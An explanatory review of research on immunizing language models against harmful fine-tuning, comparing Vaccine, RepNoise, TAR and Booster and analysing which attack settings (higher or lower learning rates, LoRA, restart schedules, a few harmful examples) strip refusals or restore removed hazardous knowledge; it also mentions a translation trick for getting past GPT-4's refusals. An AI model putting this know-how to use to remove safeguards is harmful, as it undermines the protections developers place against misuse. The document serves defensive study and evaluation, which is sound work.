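# How alignment-stage immunization methods held up under stronger fine-tuning attacks

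## Immunization before harmful fine-tuning, and how an attack's strength is measured

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests in a stage called safety alignment. Harmful fine-tuning can remove these refusals by continuing the model's training on data that include harmful requests with helpful answers. Since early 2024, researchers have tried to prevent this through alignment-stage immunization, which changes the safety training itself with the aim of keeping the model safe through any later training. Vaccine and representation noising (RepNoise) appeared between February and May 2024, followed by TAR and Booster in August and September. The original papers reported that each method worked against a particular attack, and other researchers then tried stronger ones. How to interpret the results depends on who could have launched the attack, how strong it was, and what the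 testers measured afterwards.

### Ten examples

Before any of these methods existed, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. They uploaded ten harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer, to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on them for five epochs (passes through the data), at a cost of less than 20 cents. The share of the model's answers to a separate set of forbidden instructions that got the worst mark from a GPT-4 judge rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With ten examples, the share for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. All ten fitted into one batch, so the attack on Llama took five weight updates.

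Fine-tuning lowers the loss, the model's prediction error on the answers in the data, and the procedure is the same whether or not those answers are harmful. The attack needs few examples because its effect spreads to other instructions. None of the test instructions were among the ten used for fine-tuning. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), showed that training Llama2-7B on harmful data lowered its loss on harmful answers it had never seen as well as on the ones in the data. Its loss on the original refusal examples rose as the harmful share of the data grew, so the model was losing its habit of refusing as it learned to give harmful answers.

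A company that sells fine-tuning can defend against harmful fine-tuning at several points. It can screen the uploaded data, but OpenAI's checks at the time flagged none of the 100 harmful examples in the largest version of the 2023 attack, and attackers have since learned to disguise such data. It can also alter the fine-tuning procedure or repair the model afterwards, but then it pays for extra computation on every customer's job. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) argued for acting during safety alignment because it happens once and serves every customer. The publisher of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, cannot act after release, so the protection has to be in the weights already. For that reason, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, concentrates on alignment-stage defenses.

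*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) defines the conditions a model must meet to count as immunized. Strong resistance means that harmfulness never exceeds φ, the highest level the defender will accept, however many training steps the attacker takes. Weak resistance means only that the attacker needs a great many steps to exceed φ, ideally more than the attacker can afford. The model must also remain as capable as before (stability), and its resistance must extend to harmful data that the defender did not have (generalization). A fourth condition, trainability, is optional. It requires that the model still learn harmless tasks at about the normal speed, because people with harmless projects would otherwise have a motive to remove the defense.

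### Who chooses the settings

Huang and colleagues' survey defines the service setting as one in which the customer supplies only the data, and the provider picks the training algorithm, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the number of epochs. Real services can give customers slightly more control; in 2023, OpenAI's let them set the number of epochs. But a provider has good reason to keep the learning rate low. Huang and colleagues used 1e-5 in their own experiments because it taught the customer's task well without raising harmfulness much, and they expected a mainstream provider to favor it for the same reason.

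Whoever downloads an open-weight model chooses everything, and can choose again if the first attempt fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an immunized model stays safe through 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5 but becomes unsafe at 1e-4. A service that always trains at 1e-5 never reaches the rate at which the defense fails. For the publisher of an open-weight model, the same result is nearly worthless, because an attacker can raise the rate by changing one number in a configuration file. At most, the defense adds the cost of a few failed runs. The service still faces some risk because its customers decide how many examples to upload and how many of them are harmful. In the survey's own measurements, harmfulness rose with the share of harmful examples, so a defense tested at one share may not hold at a higher one.

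Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security. Average-case safety concerns whether an ordinary user is likely to break the safeguard by accident, while worst-case security concerns whether any adversary can break it at all. They compare a good security claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 label certifies that the safe withstands an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for fifteen minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A developer who has tested against a few kinds of fine-tuning can honestly make a similarly limited claim, provided it specifies the kinds of fine-tuning and the amount of training tested.

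Huang and colleagues question whether the open-weight setting is worth defending. They ask why anyone would attack his own copy of a model, and why the publisher should be responsible for the result. This objection holds if the harm is legal liability or embarrassment, but not if it is misuse, where the attacker wants the answers for himself. Hossain and colleagues point out that open-weight models are only several months behind the leading closed models, whose developers warn of dangerous capabilities. Huang and colleagues also doubt that a defense is possible against someone with full control of the training, and this objection is harder to dismiss.

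*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers more finely. Some can only upload data to a service, while others hold the weights. The paper also includes attackers who slip bad examples into someone else's training data and those who publish an add-on for others to merge into their models. For immunization, the important distinction is still whether the attacker controls the training settings.

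### What a tester can turn up

Most of the stronger attacks on immunized models are the old attack with one or more of these settings changed.

| Setting | What it is |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | The factor that sets how far each update moves the weights |
| Steps | The number of weight updates, one per batch; more epochs or smaller batches mean more steps |
| Optimizer | The rule that turns the error on a batch into a change of weights, such as AdamW; a schedule may raise or lower the learning rate along the way |
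| Dataset size | The number of examples in the fine-tuning data |
| Harmful ratio (p) | The share of those examples that are harmful, from 0 (benign data) to 1 (harmful data only) |
| Kind of data | Where the examples come from and what they look like: the defender's own harmful dataset or a different one, another language, ordinary harmless text |
| Full or LoRA training | Whether training changes all the model's weights or only small matrices added to them |

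Published attacks differ widely in the settings listed in this table. Qi and colleagues in 2023 used 10 to 100 examples, all harmful, and trained all of Llama's weights at a learning rate of 5e-5. A typical run in the survey by Huang and colleagues uses 1,000 examples, most of them from a harmless sentiment-classification task, and trains with LoRA for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5. Both are harmful fine-tuning, but a defense that withstands one may not withstand the other.

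Raising a setting does not always make the attack stronger. The 100-example attack of 2023 worked about equally well over a range of epochs, and a very high learning rate can damage the model so badly that it can't usefully answer any request, harmful or not. Rosati and colleagues therefore advise testers to sweep the learning rate from a value too low for the model to learn anything up to one that ruins it. Hossain and colleagues use an automated search, which anyone with the model's weights could also use. It runs 40 trials for each pairing of attack and model and keeps the one that makes the model most harmful while leaving its abilities largely intact.

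### Counting harmful exposures

Attacks that differ in size, ratio and epochs are awkward to compare, and a rough common measure helps. In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues count the harmful examples in a user's data as the dataset size times p. Multiplying by the number of epochs gives the harmful exposures, the number of times that training shows the model a harmful example:

harmful exposures = dataset size × p × epochs

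Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at p = 0.1 for 20 epochs exposes the model to 1,000 × 0.1 × 20 = 2,000 harmful examples, counting repeats. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used 10 × 1 × 5 = 50.

The number of exposures doesn't account for the learning rate, a serious omission. With an optimizer like AdamW, the size of an update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so 2,000 exposures at 1e-4 can move the weights much further than 2,000 at 1e-5. Fifty exposures were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that doesn't mean an attack with 2,000 is forty times as strong.

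Counting exposures also treats a repeated example like a new one. The 2,000 exposures above come from 100 distinct examples shown 20 times each. A dataset of 2,000 different harmful examples, each seen once, has the same total but probably covers far more kinds of request. The 2023 results on Llama-2-7b-Chat only hint at how much this matters, because exposures rose along with the number of distinct examples. After five epochs, the harmfulness rate was 50.0% with 10 distinct examples (50 exposures), 80.3% with 50 (250 exposures) and 80.0% with 100 (500 exposures).

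For entirely benign data the count is zero, although such data can weaken refusals too.

### Scoring the result

Most immunization papers report two percentages. The harmful score (HS) is the percentage of the model's answers to held-out harmful prompts that are flagged as unsafe by a moderation model, a classifier built to recognize unsafe text. A lower HS is better for the defender. Fine-tuning accuracy (FA) is the model's accuracy on the legitimate task the user was fine-tuning it for, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence or solving school mathematics problems. Both measures are needed because a defense could keep HS low simply by preventing the model from learning anything. Some papers call the harmful score the attack success rate, and some use GPT-4 with a five-point scale instead of a moderation model.

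A flag says that an answer is unsafe. It does not say that the answer would help anyone. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ran into this when they tried to reproduce a published trick for getting past GPT-4's refusals by translating the request into Scots Gaelic. The reported success rate was 43%. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their StrongREJECT score runs from 0 to 1 and takes usefulness into account:

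score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model grades the answer's specificity and persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those grades rescaled to 0–1. A refusal scores 0, and so does fluent nonsense graded 1 on both. An answer graded 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63.

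Souly and colleagues checked StrongREJECT scores against human ratings of 1,361 answers. A method that searched for refusal phrases overrated harmfulness by 0.48 on average on the same 0-to-1 scale, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. Most of the answers came from prompt tricks rather than fine-tuned models, though the test included one model that had been trained not to refuse. A StrongREJECT score of 0.6 and a harmful score of 60% are therefore different measurements, and no formula converts one into the other.

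### Compared with what?

A defended model's harmful score after an attack can only be interpreted by comparison with an undefended control, which is the same model with ordinary safety training, put through the identical attack. Results tables often label this control SFT, for supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to reproduce given answers, in this case refusals. If the defended model scores 20% and the control scores 75%, the defense had an effect, but if the control scores 22%, the attack was too weak to show much about the defense.

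The undefended control is also needed to interpret high scores. Hossain and colleagues found that the most damaging attack on each undefended model with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached a StrongREJECT score between 0.86 and 0.90. A defended model of that size that scores 0.85 after an attack has therefore gained almost nothing from its defense.

Beating the control is still a low bar. Rosati and colleagues consider two thresholds for success. Under the stricter one, the attacked model must be no more harmful than the original was before the attack. Under the looser one, it must only be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. They regard the looser threshold as a first research goal on difficult datasets, not as a real defense. Most of the field competes on results between these two thresholds.

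Evaluations need to measure capability alongside harmfulness, usually with a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, because both immunization and attacks can damage the model. Immunization that damages the model lowers its harmfulness score too, since a model that can't write coherently can't give useful harmful answers. When Hossain and colleagues searched for attack settings that maximized only the StrongREJECT score, full fine-tuning cut the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the MMLU-Pro benchmark from 59% to 18%. The model complied readily but had lost most of the capability that would make its compliance dangerous. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if MMLU-Pro accuracy falls by no more than 10% relative to the model before the attack.

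Recent papers increasingly report all of these results together. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harmful scores across a range of epochs and learning rates, accuracy on four general benchmarks, and accuracy after harmless fine-tuning on three other tasks.

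## August 2024: the first tests at higher learning rates, more epochs and more data

*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya et al., 2024) reported the first systematic search for training settings that defeat *Vaccine*. Tiansheng Huang led both papers. *Antidote* tested two immunization methods: Vaccine, which disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that the model learns to keep refusing despite such disturbances, and RepNoise, which pushes the representations of harmful text toward random noise. It fine-tuned the immunized models at various learning rates, for various numbers of epochs, and on datasets of different sizes and harmful ratios. In nearly every run that included harmful data and taught the model the user's task, both methods left the model about as harmful as the undefended control.

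The team was also proposing a new defense, Antidote, which is applied after fine-tuning. It estimates which weights matter most for producing harmful text and sets a fixed share of them to zero. Researchers with a new method have a motive to choose tests that older methods fail, but one of the older methods here was the lead author's own. Huang and colleagues note alongside the preprint that the AI conference AAAI rejected the paper before ICML, another AI conference, accepted it. In the abstract they published in 2025, they still claim that a large learning rate or many epochs "can easily invalidate the defense". The figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

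### The default attack

Huang and colleagues gave the pretrained Llama2-7B model 20 epochs of safety training on 5,000 examples, using Vaccine, RepNoise or ordinary supervised fine-tuning (the control). They then fine-tuned each resulting model on a user's dataset that mixed a legitimate task with harmful examples. Both stages used LoRA, each with its own set of added matrices.

By default, the user's dataset had 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, and training ran for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-4. This gives 20,000 harmful exposures, from 1,000 distinct examples shown 20 times each. When Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine on a sentiment-classification task in the original paper, they used 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 1e-5, also for 20 epochs, so the new default had five times the data and ten times the learning rate.

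The harmful examples came from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and answers with safety labels. So did the safety training data, the harmful data that RepNoise needs, and the 1,000 held-out prompts for the harmful score. Using the same source should have helped RepNoise, because the attack used the same kind of data that the method had trained on. But Huang and colleagues found that RepNoise's default settings could make training unstable in their setup, so they changed two of its coefficients, which may explain some of its poor results. They left the strength of Vaccine's disturbances at its default.

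Vaccine and RepNoise both took about twice as long as ordinary safety training and used more memory. On an Nvidia H100 processor, ordinary safety training took 0.92 hours and used 35 GB of memory. Vaccine took 1.84 hours and used 56 GB, and RepNoise took 1.97 hours and used 75 GB.

### Learning rate

The learning-rate test used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, as the user's task. All other settings stayed at their defaults, so each run had the same 20,000 harmful exposures.

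| Learning rate | HS, control (%) | HS, Vaccine (%) | HS, RepNoise (%) | FA, control (%) | FA, Vaccine (%) | FA, RepNoise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-7 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 1e-6 | 70.3 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| 1e-5 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| 1e-4 | 77.8 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 23.5 |
| 1e-3 | 79.8 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 23.3 | 25.8 | 24.7 |

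Vaccine's harmful score was 6.3 points below the control's at a learning rate of 1e-7 and 4.3 points below at 1e-6. At 1e-5 the gap was 0.7 points, and at 1e-4 Vaccine did worse than the control. Vaccine's score was 2.2 points lower on average across all five rates, but nearly all of that difference came from the two lowest.

At learning rates of 1e-7 and 1e-6, the model hardly learned the user's task. The control solved 43 of 1,000 test problems at 1e-7 and 140 at 1e-6, compared with 231 at 1e-5. The model with Vaccine solved even fewer, 18 at 1e-7 and 109 at 1e-6.

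Vaccine may therefore have slowed learning in general, not just the learning of harmful answers. At a learning rate of 1e-6, Vaccine had an accuracy of 10.9% and a harmful score of 66.0. As a rough check, linear interpolation between the control's results at 1e-7 and 1e-6 gives a harmful score of about 65 at the same accuracy. Interpolating from two points is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that Vaccine offered a better trade-off between safety and learning than training an undefended model a little less.

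RepNoise scored within half a point of the control at the two lowest learning rates. Its best result was at 1e-3, where it scored 4.3 points lower than the control and the model had learned the task. The moderation model still flagged three-quarters of its answers at that rate.

With 1,000 test prompts, sampling alone can make two scores near 80% differ by about 3.5 points, and two scores near 50% by about 4.4 (95% margins, treating the two sets of answers as independent). Vaccine's lead at 1e-7 is larger than the margin, but its lead at 1e-6 and RepNoise's at 1e-3 are about equal to it. These margins leave out variation between training runs, which may be larger. Huang and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, without repeated runs or error bars, so the small differences in the table aren't enough to rank the methods.

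A more serious weakness is that the control's score was probably already high before fine-tuning. The control scored 52.8 at a learning rate so low that it had learned almost no mathematics. Huang and colleagues report no score from before fine-tuning, but their results for two other defenses suggest that it was already about that high. Both defenses act during fine-tuning and start from the same safety-trained model as the control. Lisa alternates between safety data and the user's data, while LDIFS penalizes changes in the model's internal representations. At a learning rate of 1e-7, Lisa scored 52.3 and LDIFS 53.2. All three scores are within a point of each other, most likely because none of the methods had changed the model much.

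The undefended model was therefore probably giving unsafe answers to about half of the harmful prompts before the attack began. Llama-2-7b-Chat gave unsafe answers to only 0.3% before the ten-example attack of 2023, though that test used different prompts and a different judge. *Antidote* shows that Vaccine and RepNoise added little to weak safety training, but not how well either would work on top of the much more thorough safety training of a commercial chat model.

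### Epochs, dataset size and harmful ratio

The other tests all used a learning rate of 1e-4. The epoch test kept GSM8K as the user's task, while the tests of dataset size and harmful ratio used SST2, in which the model labels a sentence's sentiment as positive or negative.

| Attack at 1e-4 | Harmful exposures | HS, control (%) | HS, Vaccine (%) | HS, RepNoise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1 epoch | 1,000 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
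| GSM8K, 5 epochs | 5,000 | 78.9 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K, 10 epochs | 10,000 | 79.9 | 79.6 | 79.0 |
| GSM8K, 20 epochs | 20,000 | 77.8 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| GSM8K, 40 epochs | 40,000 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| SST2, 100 examples | 400 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| SST2, 1,000 examples | 4,000 | 76.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| SST2, 2,000 examples | 8,000 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 78.8 |
| SST2, 3,000 examples | 12,000 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 78.6 |
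| SST2, 5,000 examples | 20,000 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 77.9 |
| SST2, p = 0.05 | 5,000 | 76.7 | 80.2 | 79.2 |
| SST2, p = 0.1 | 10,000 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 79.5 |
| SST2, p = 0.5 | 50,000 | 80.2 | 81.9 | 82.6 |

The GSM8K runs used 5,000 examples at p = 0.2. The runs that vary dataset size also used p = 0.2. The runs in the last three rows used 5,000 examples. All the SST2 runs lasted 20 epochs.

At this learning rate, a single pass through the harmful examples was enough to erase the benefit. After that epoch, the model with Vaccine scored 0.7 points below the control and the one with RepNoise 0.2 points below. One epoch was still a fair amount of training, since the batch size was apparently five (the preprint gives this number as the learning rate, evidently by mistake), which would mean 1,000 weight updates. The control had also learned most of the mathematics it would learn, reaching 21.0% accuracy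 after one epoch and peaking at 26.5% after ten.

Training for longer made little difference to any of the three models. From one epoch to 40, the control's harmful score rose by 2.2 points, Vaccine's by 4.6 and RepNoise's by 4.5, mostly in the first few epochs. The defenses had already failed after one epoch, so these figures are poor evidence that many epochs break them. Huang and colleagues base that claim partly on a separate graph, whose caption gives a learning rate of 1e-5. They report that harmful scores also tended to rise with the number of epochs in that graph. More epochs could be what breaks the defenses at 1e-5, because in the learning-rate test they had lost their advantage at that rate after 20 epochs but might have had one earlier.

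Vaccine and RepNoise failed to lower the score even in the smallest attack, where only 20 of the user's 100 examples were harmful. The control scored 65.5, well below the apparent ceiling of 76 to 81 where most of its scores lie, and both defenses scored about a point higher. The larger attacks were also weak enough for a defense to make a visible difference. With the default attack on SST2, Lisa scored 68.2 and Antidote 64.6, and both kept accuracy above 93%, compared with 95.2% for the control.

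Once the dataset contained some harmful examples, adding more had surprisingly little effect. Increasing them from 250 (p = 0.05) to 2,500 (p = 0.5) raised the control's score by only 3.5 points. Vaccine and RepNoise had higher (worse) scores than the control at both levels. Huang and colleagues' averages for this test put RepNoise slightly ahead of the control (72.3 against 73.5), but only because they include a run on clean data, where RepNoise did better by 9.9 points. Over the four runs with harmful data, RepNoise averages 79.8 and the control 78.8.

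The pattern held for other tasks and models. Huang and colleagues repeated the default attack with a news-classification task and a general instruction-following task, and on two other pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Together with the runs in the table, that makes 17 different attacks at a learning rate of 1e-4 with some harmful data. Vaccine beat the control in 13 of them and RepNoise in 10, but neither did so by more than 2.1 points. On Gemma-7B, RepNoise also had lower accuracy on the sentiment task, at 88.8% compared with 96.2% for the control.

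The safer reading of the count is that neither method made a detectable difference at this learning rate. The count doesn't establish that Vaccine makes a model easier to attack, because many of these runs may have started from a single copy of the model with Vaccine and a single copy of the control. If so, one copy that happened to be slightly easier or harder to attack would tilt every comparison in the same direction.

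The tests also support only limited conclusions about dataset size and harmful ratio, because each test changed one setting and left the others at the default, where both defenses had already failed. The runs with less harmful data all used a learning rate of 1e-4, and the runs at lower rates all used 1,000 harmful examples, so the tests could not show whether Vaccine can withstand, for example, 100 harmful examples at 1e-5 but not 1,000. They show that a learning rate of 1e-4 is enough to defeat the defenses even when the attack is small in other ways, but not how much harmful data it takes at a lower rate.

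### Why a low learning rate is not a way out

Huang and colleagues call the problem the "hyper-parameter sensitivity issue". Hyper-parameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. A company that sells fine-tuning could stay at learning rates where the defense works, but Huang and colleagues argue that some tasks need a higher learning rate and more epochs for the model to learn them properly.

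Their GSM8K results support this, although they also show that the rate doesn't have to be very large. The control reached 23.1% accuracy at 1e-5, did no better at 1e-4, and hardly any better at 1e-3. The customer therefore needs only 1e-5, and the defenses had already lost their advantage at that rate. The undefended model scored 80.1 there. The same rate did little harm in the later survey by Huang and co-authors, which used smaller datasets and an easier task, so a provider can't assume that a rate that was safe for one customer's data will be safe for another's.

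The paper briefly explains the failure of alignment-stage methods by saying that a larger learning rate makes it easier for fine-tuning to undo the immunization. The original RepNoise paper had reported the same effect and explained it in the same way. More epochs, according to the newer paper, do the same thing by giving training longer to work. This explanation is plausible, but it comes close to restating the result. It doesn't identify what changes inside the model, or why Vaccine should fail between learning rates of 1e-6 and 1e-5.

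Their measurements of harmful embedding drift go a little further. An embedding here is the list of numbers that represents a text inside the model. To measure the drift, they ran the safety training examples through the model before and after the user's fine-tuning and took the length of the difference between the two sets of embeddings:

drift = ‖embeddings after fine-tuning − embeddings before fine-tuning‖

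A drift of zero would mean that the model still represents the harmful requests and their refusals exactly as it did after safety training. *Vaccine* had proposed that this drift is why harmful fine-tuning works. Huang and colleagues found that drift grew with both the learning rate and the number of epochs in every method they tested except Antidote. This included Vaccine, which was built to resist drift.

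It is less clear whether the drift causes the harmful answers, because a higher learning rate moves all the weights further and could increase both drift and harmfulness without one causing the other. Antidote provides somewhat better evidence. Before its pruning step, the model is identical to the control, with the same drift and harmful behavior, and pruning reduces both. But pruning sets a large share of the weights to zero, which changes much else in the model, including its ability at the user's task. On GSM8K at a learning rate of 1e-4, accuracy fell from 21.9% to 16.1%.

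LDIFS restricts changes to a model's representations. At a learning rate of 1e-4, it lowered the harmful score on GSM8K to 68.5, from 77.8 for the control, but accuracy was only 6.1%. On the easier sentiment task, it kept accuracy at 93.2%. When a task requires the model to change a good deal, a defense that restricts change can prevent it from learning the task as well as the harmful behavior.

Vaccine did show one possible benefit at a learning rate of 1e-4, when Huang and colleagues combined it with their new method, Antidote. At each of three harmful ratios, a model given Vaccine before fine-tuning and Antidote's pruning afterwards scored between 2.3 and 2.8 points lower than a model given only the pruning. Each of these differences is small enough to be chance. If they are real, some of Vaccine's effect on the weights survived fine-tuning but showed only after the pruning.

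## August to September 2024: TAR and Booster train against a simulated attack

Vaccine and RepNoise alter the model's internal representations in the hope that later fine-tuning will have less effect, but neither simulates a fine-tuning attack during safety training. In the late summer of 2024, two teams took the more direct approach of running a small harmful fine-tuning attack within the defense's own training and adjusting the weights so that the attack would achieve little. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) at the beginning of August, and *Booster* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) followed about a month later. Tiansheng Huang, the lead author of *Booster*, had also led the sweep in which Vaccine and RepNoise failed.

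The two teams planned for different attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues wanted to protect open-weight models from people who control all the training settings, while Huang and colleagues assumed a company that sells fine-tuning and picks the settings itself. Tamirisa and colleagues' revised paper and Huang and colleagues' *Booster* both appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

### How TAR simulates an attack

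TAR's main experiments concern knowledge rather than refusals. The aim was to remove expert knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and to prevent an attacker from restoring it by fine-tuning the model on texts about the subject. Tamirisa and colleagues measured this knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions.

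The first stage is an ordinary safeguard that pushes the model's internal representations of the restricted texts toward random ones. On its own it broke easily, and biosecurity accuracy averaged 61.6% after attack. The second stage, tamper-resistance training, has 750 rounds. In each round, an inner loop fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At intervals along the way, for example after every fourth step, the training code measures a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked weights, using restricted texts that the simulated attack did not train on. It then discards the attacked weights, returns to the model from before the attack, and updates that model to reduce two losses together:

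λ_TR × (average tamper-resistance loss after simulated attacks) + λ_retain × (retain loss before any attack)

The retain loss preserves the model's ordinary abilities. It is the sum of the model's prediction error on harmless text and the squared distance between the model's current representations of that text and the ones it had before this stage. In the biosecurity runs, λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1.

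TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had added a fixed shift. An exact update would have to account for how each change to the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical for a model with eight billion weights.

When Tamirisa and colleagues used the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed as the tamper-resistance loss, the model learned to raise the attacker's loss steeply for the first few steps, but the loss at later steps remained low. They had more success with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Entropy peaks at ln 128,256, or about 11.76, when all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary are equally likely. Training the attacked model toward high entropy eventually blocked the simulated attack from start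 to finish.

For biosecurity, the training used six simulated attacks, which combined three kinds of data with learning rates of 2e-5 and 4e-5. All six used AdamW and a batch size of 64, and they updated all the weights rather than using LoRA.

### TAR's own stress tests

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They reduced this to hundreds of steps after a retest by other researchers exposed problems in the original experiments. The results below come from the revised paper, which used 26 attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the others. The revised paper lists the number of steps among the settings that the tests varied, but all these attacks ran for 500 steps, which is still nearly eight times as long as the simulated attacks.

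Each cell in the table gives the model's accuracy on the restricted subject after attacks at 2e-5 and 4e-5, averaged over three runs. The row for 2e-6 instead gives results from one run without warm-up and one with warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 30 steps.

| Attack on TAR, 500 steps | Biosecurity (%) | Chemical (%) | Cyber (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, restricted texts, all weights | 25, 25 | 25, 23 | 28, 25 |
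| Harmless texts only | 24, 24 | 31, 24 | 30, 31 |
| A restricted dataset new to the defense | 24, 24 | not tested | not tested |
| Harmless and restricted texts in sequence | 30, 28 | 38, 23 | 27, 28 |
| Schedule-free AdamW | 25, 28 | 24, 25 | 32, 24 |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 24, 25 | 24, 23 | 26, 24 |
| Adadelta | 43, 44 | 29, 30 | 24, 28 |
| Learning rate of 2e-6 | 60, 61 | 27, 30 | 25, 26 |
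| Warm-up | 25, 25 | 25, 23 | 29, 25 |
| Learning rate with restarts (SGDR) | 53, 52 | 25, 25 | 33, 36 |
| Batch size of 32 | 25, 28 | 28, 23 | 28, 24 |
| Batch size of 128 | 26, 24 | 24, 23 | 26, 24 |
| LoRA | 68, 62 | 38, 32 | 36, 34 |
| *Undefended model* | *70.5* | *47.8* | *46.4* |

On average, attacks raised the accuracy of TAR's biosecurity model from 28.1% to 35.2%. Four other knowledge-removal methods, none designed to resist fine-tuning, averaged between 61.3% and 66.0% after the same attacks. TAR's resistance also carried over to longer attacks, different batch sizes and a new dataset, so it was not limited to the exact attacks used in training.

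LoRA fine-tuning broke the biosecurity safeguard almost completely, restoring accuracy to 68% at the lower learning rate. It was also among the most effective attacks on the other two models, but recovered only about a third to just over half of the gap between guessing and the undefended score. Tamirisa and colleagues name LoRA-type training and some learning rates outside the simulated range as TAR's weak points.

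An attack with a learning rate of 2e-6, a tenth of the lowest simulated rate, defeated the biosecurity safeguard and raised accuracy to about 60%. Vaccine and RepNoise, by contrast, had failed as the rate went up. Attacks at the simulated rates may damage the model before it can learn much. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR withstands an attack, the model also does badly on unrelated subjects. A lower rate may avoid that damage. The SGDR schedule repeatedly lowers the rate before raising it again sharply, so its partial success may have the same cause.

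No attack in the list used a learning rate above 4e-5, the highest in the simulated attacks. The tests therefore did not include higher learning rates, where Vaccine and RepNoise had failed.

After some attacks broke earlier versions of TAR, the team also added them to the tests and changed the defense in response. One of these attacks, which used harmless and restricted texts in sequence, raised biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version of it to the simulated attacks reduced this to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch TAR's weaknesses, which seems right provided they find the weaknesses before release.

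### Results for different optimizers

Changing the optimizer alone rarely defeated TAR. Schedule-free AdamW and SGD left all three models performing close to random guessing. Adadelta, which scales each weight's update using that weight's past gradients and updates, recovered about two-fifths of the gap on the biosecurity model but little on the others.

SGD's failure is weak evidence of robustness because the SGD attacks used the same range of learning rates as the AdamW attacks. AdamW rescales its updates and SGD does not, so a rate that suits AdamW can be far too low for SGD. The same SGD attacks left a model treated with LLMU, another knowledge-removal method, at 27% and 30% accuracy, about where it had started, while AdamW raised it to 63%. SGD did restore accuracy to 70% on a model treated with RMU, so it was not too weak in every case.

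*TamperBench* (Hossain and colleagues) later extended its automated search for LoRA attacks to include SGD and AdaFactor, but the best attacks still used AdamW, with StrongREJECT scores of about 0.63. Increasing the harmful dataset from 64 to 3,000 examples strengthened the attacks more, raising the best scores to about 0.7. On image models, however, *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) found that changing the optimizer weakened the protection of a defense called CondNum. Switching optimizers probably doesn't help an attacker much in general, but it can still weaken a defense that has adapted to a particular one.

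### What TAR costs, and how well it protects refusals

TAR reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 10.6 percentage points on average. The biosecurity model's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 kept general accuracy at 62.5% but raised the average biosecurity score after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%. The biosecurity model could still learn some useful material, as gentle fine-tuning on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and its biosecurity score by only two.

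A smaller experiment tested refusals, which are closer to what Vaccine and RepNoise protect. The simulated attacks trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful answers for 64 steps, and the tamper-resistance loss rewarded the attacked model for still preferring refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished model by fine-tuning it on 541 harmful conversations for ten epochs (5,410 harmful exposures), at learning rates from 1e-5 to 4e-5.

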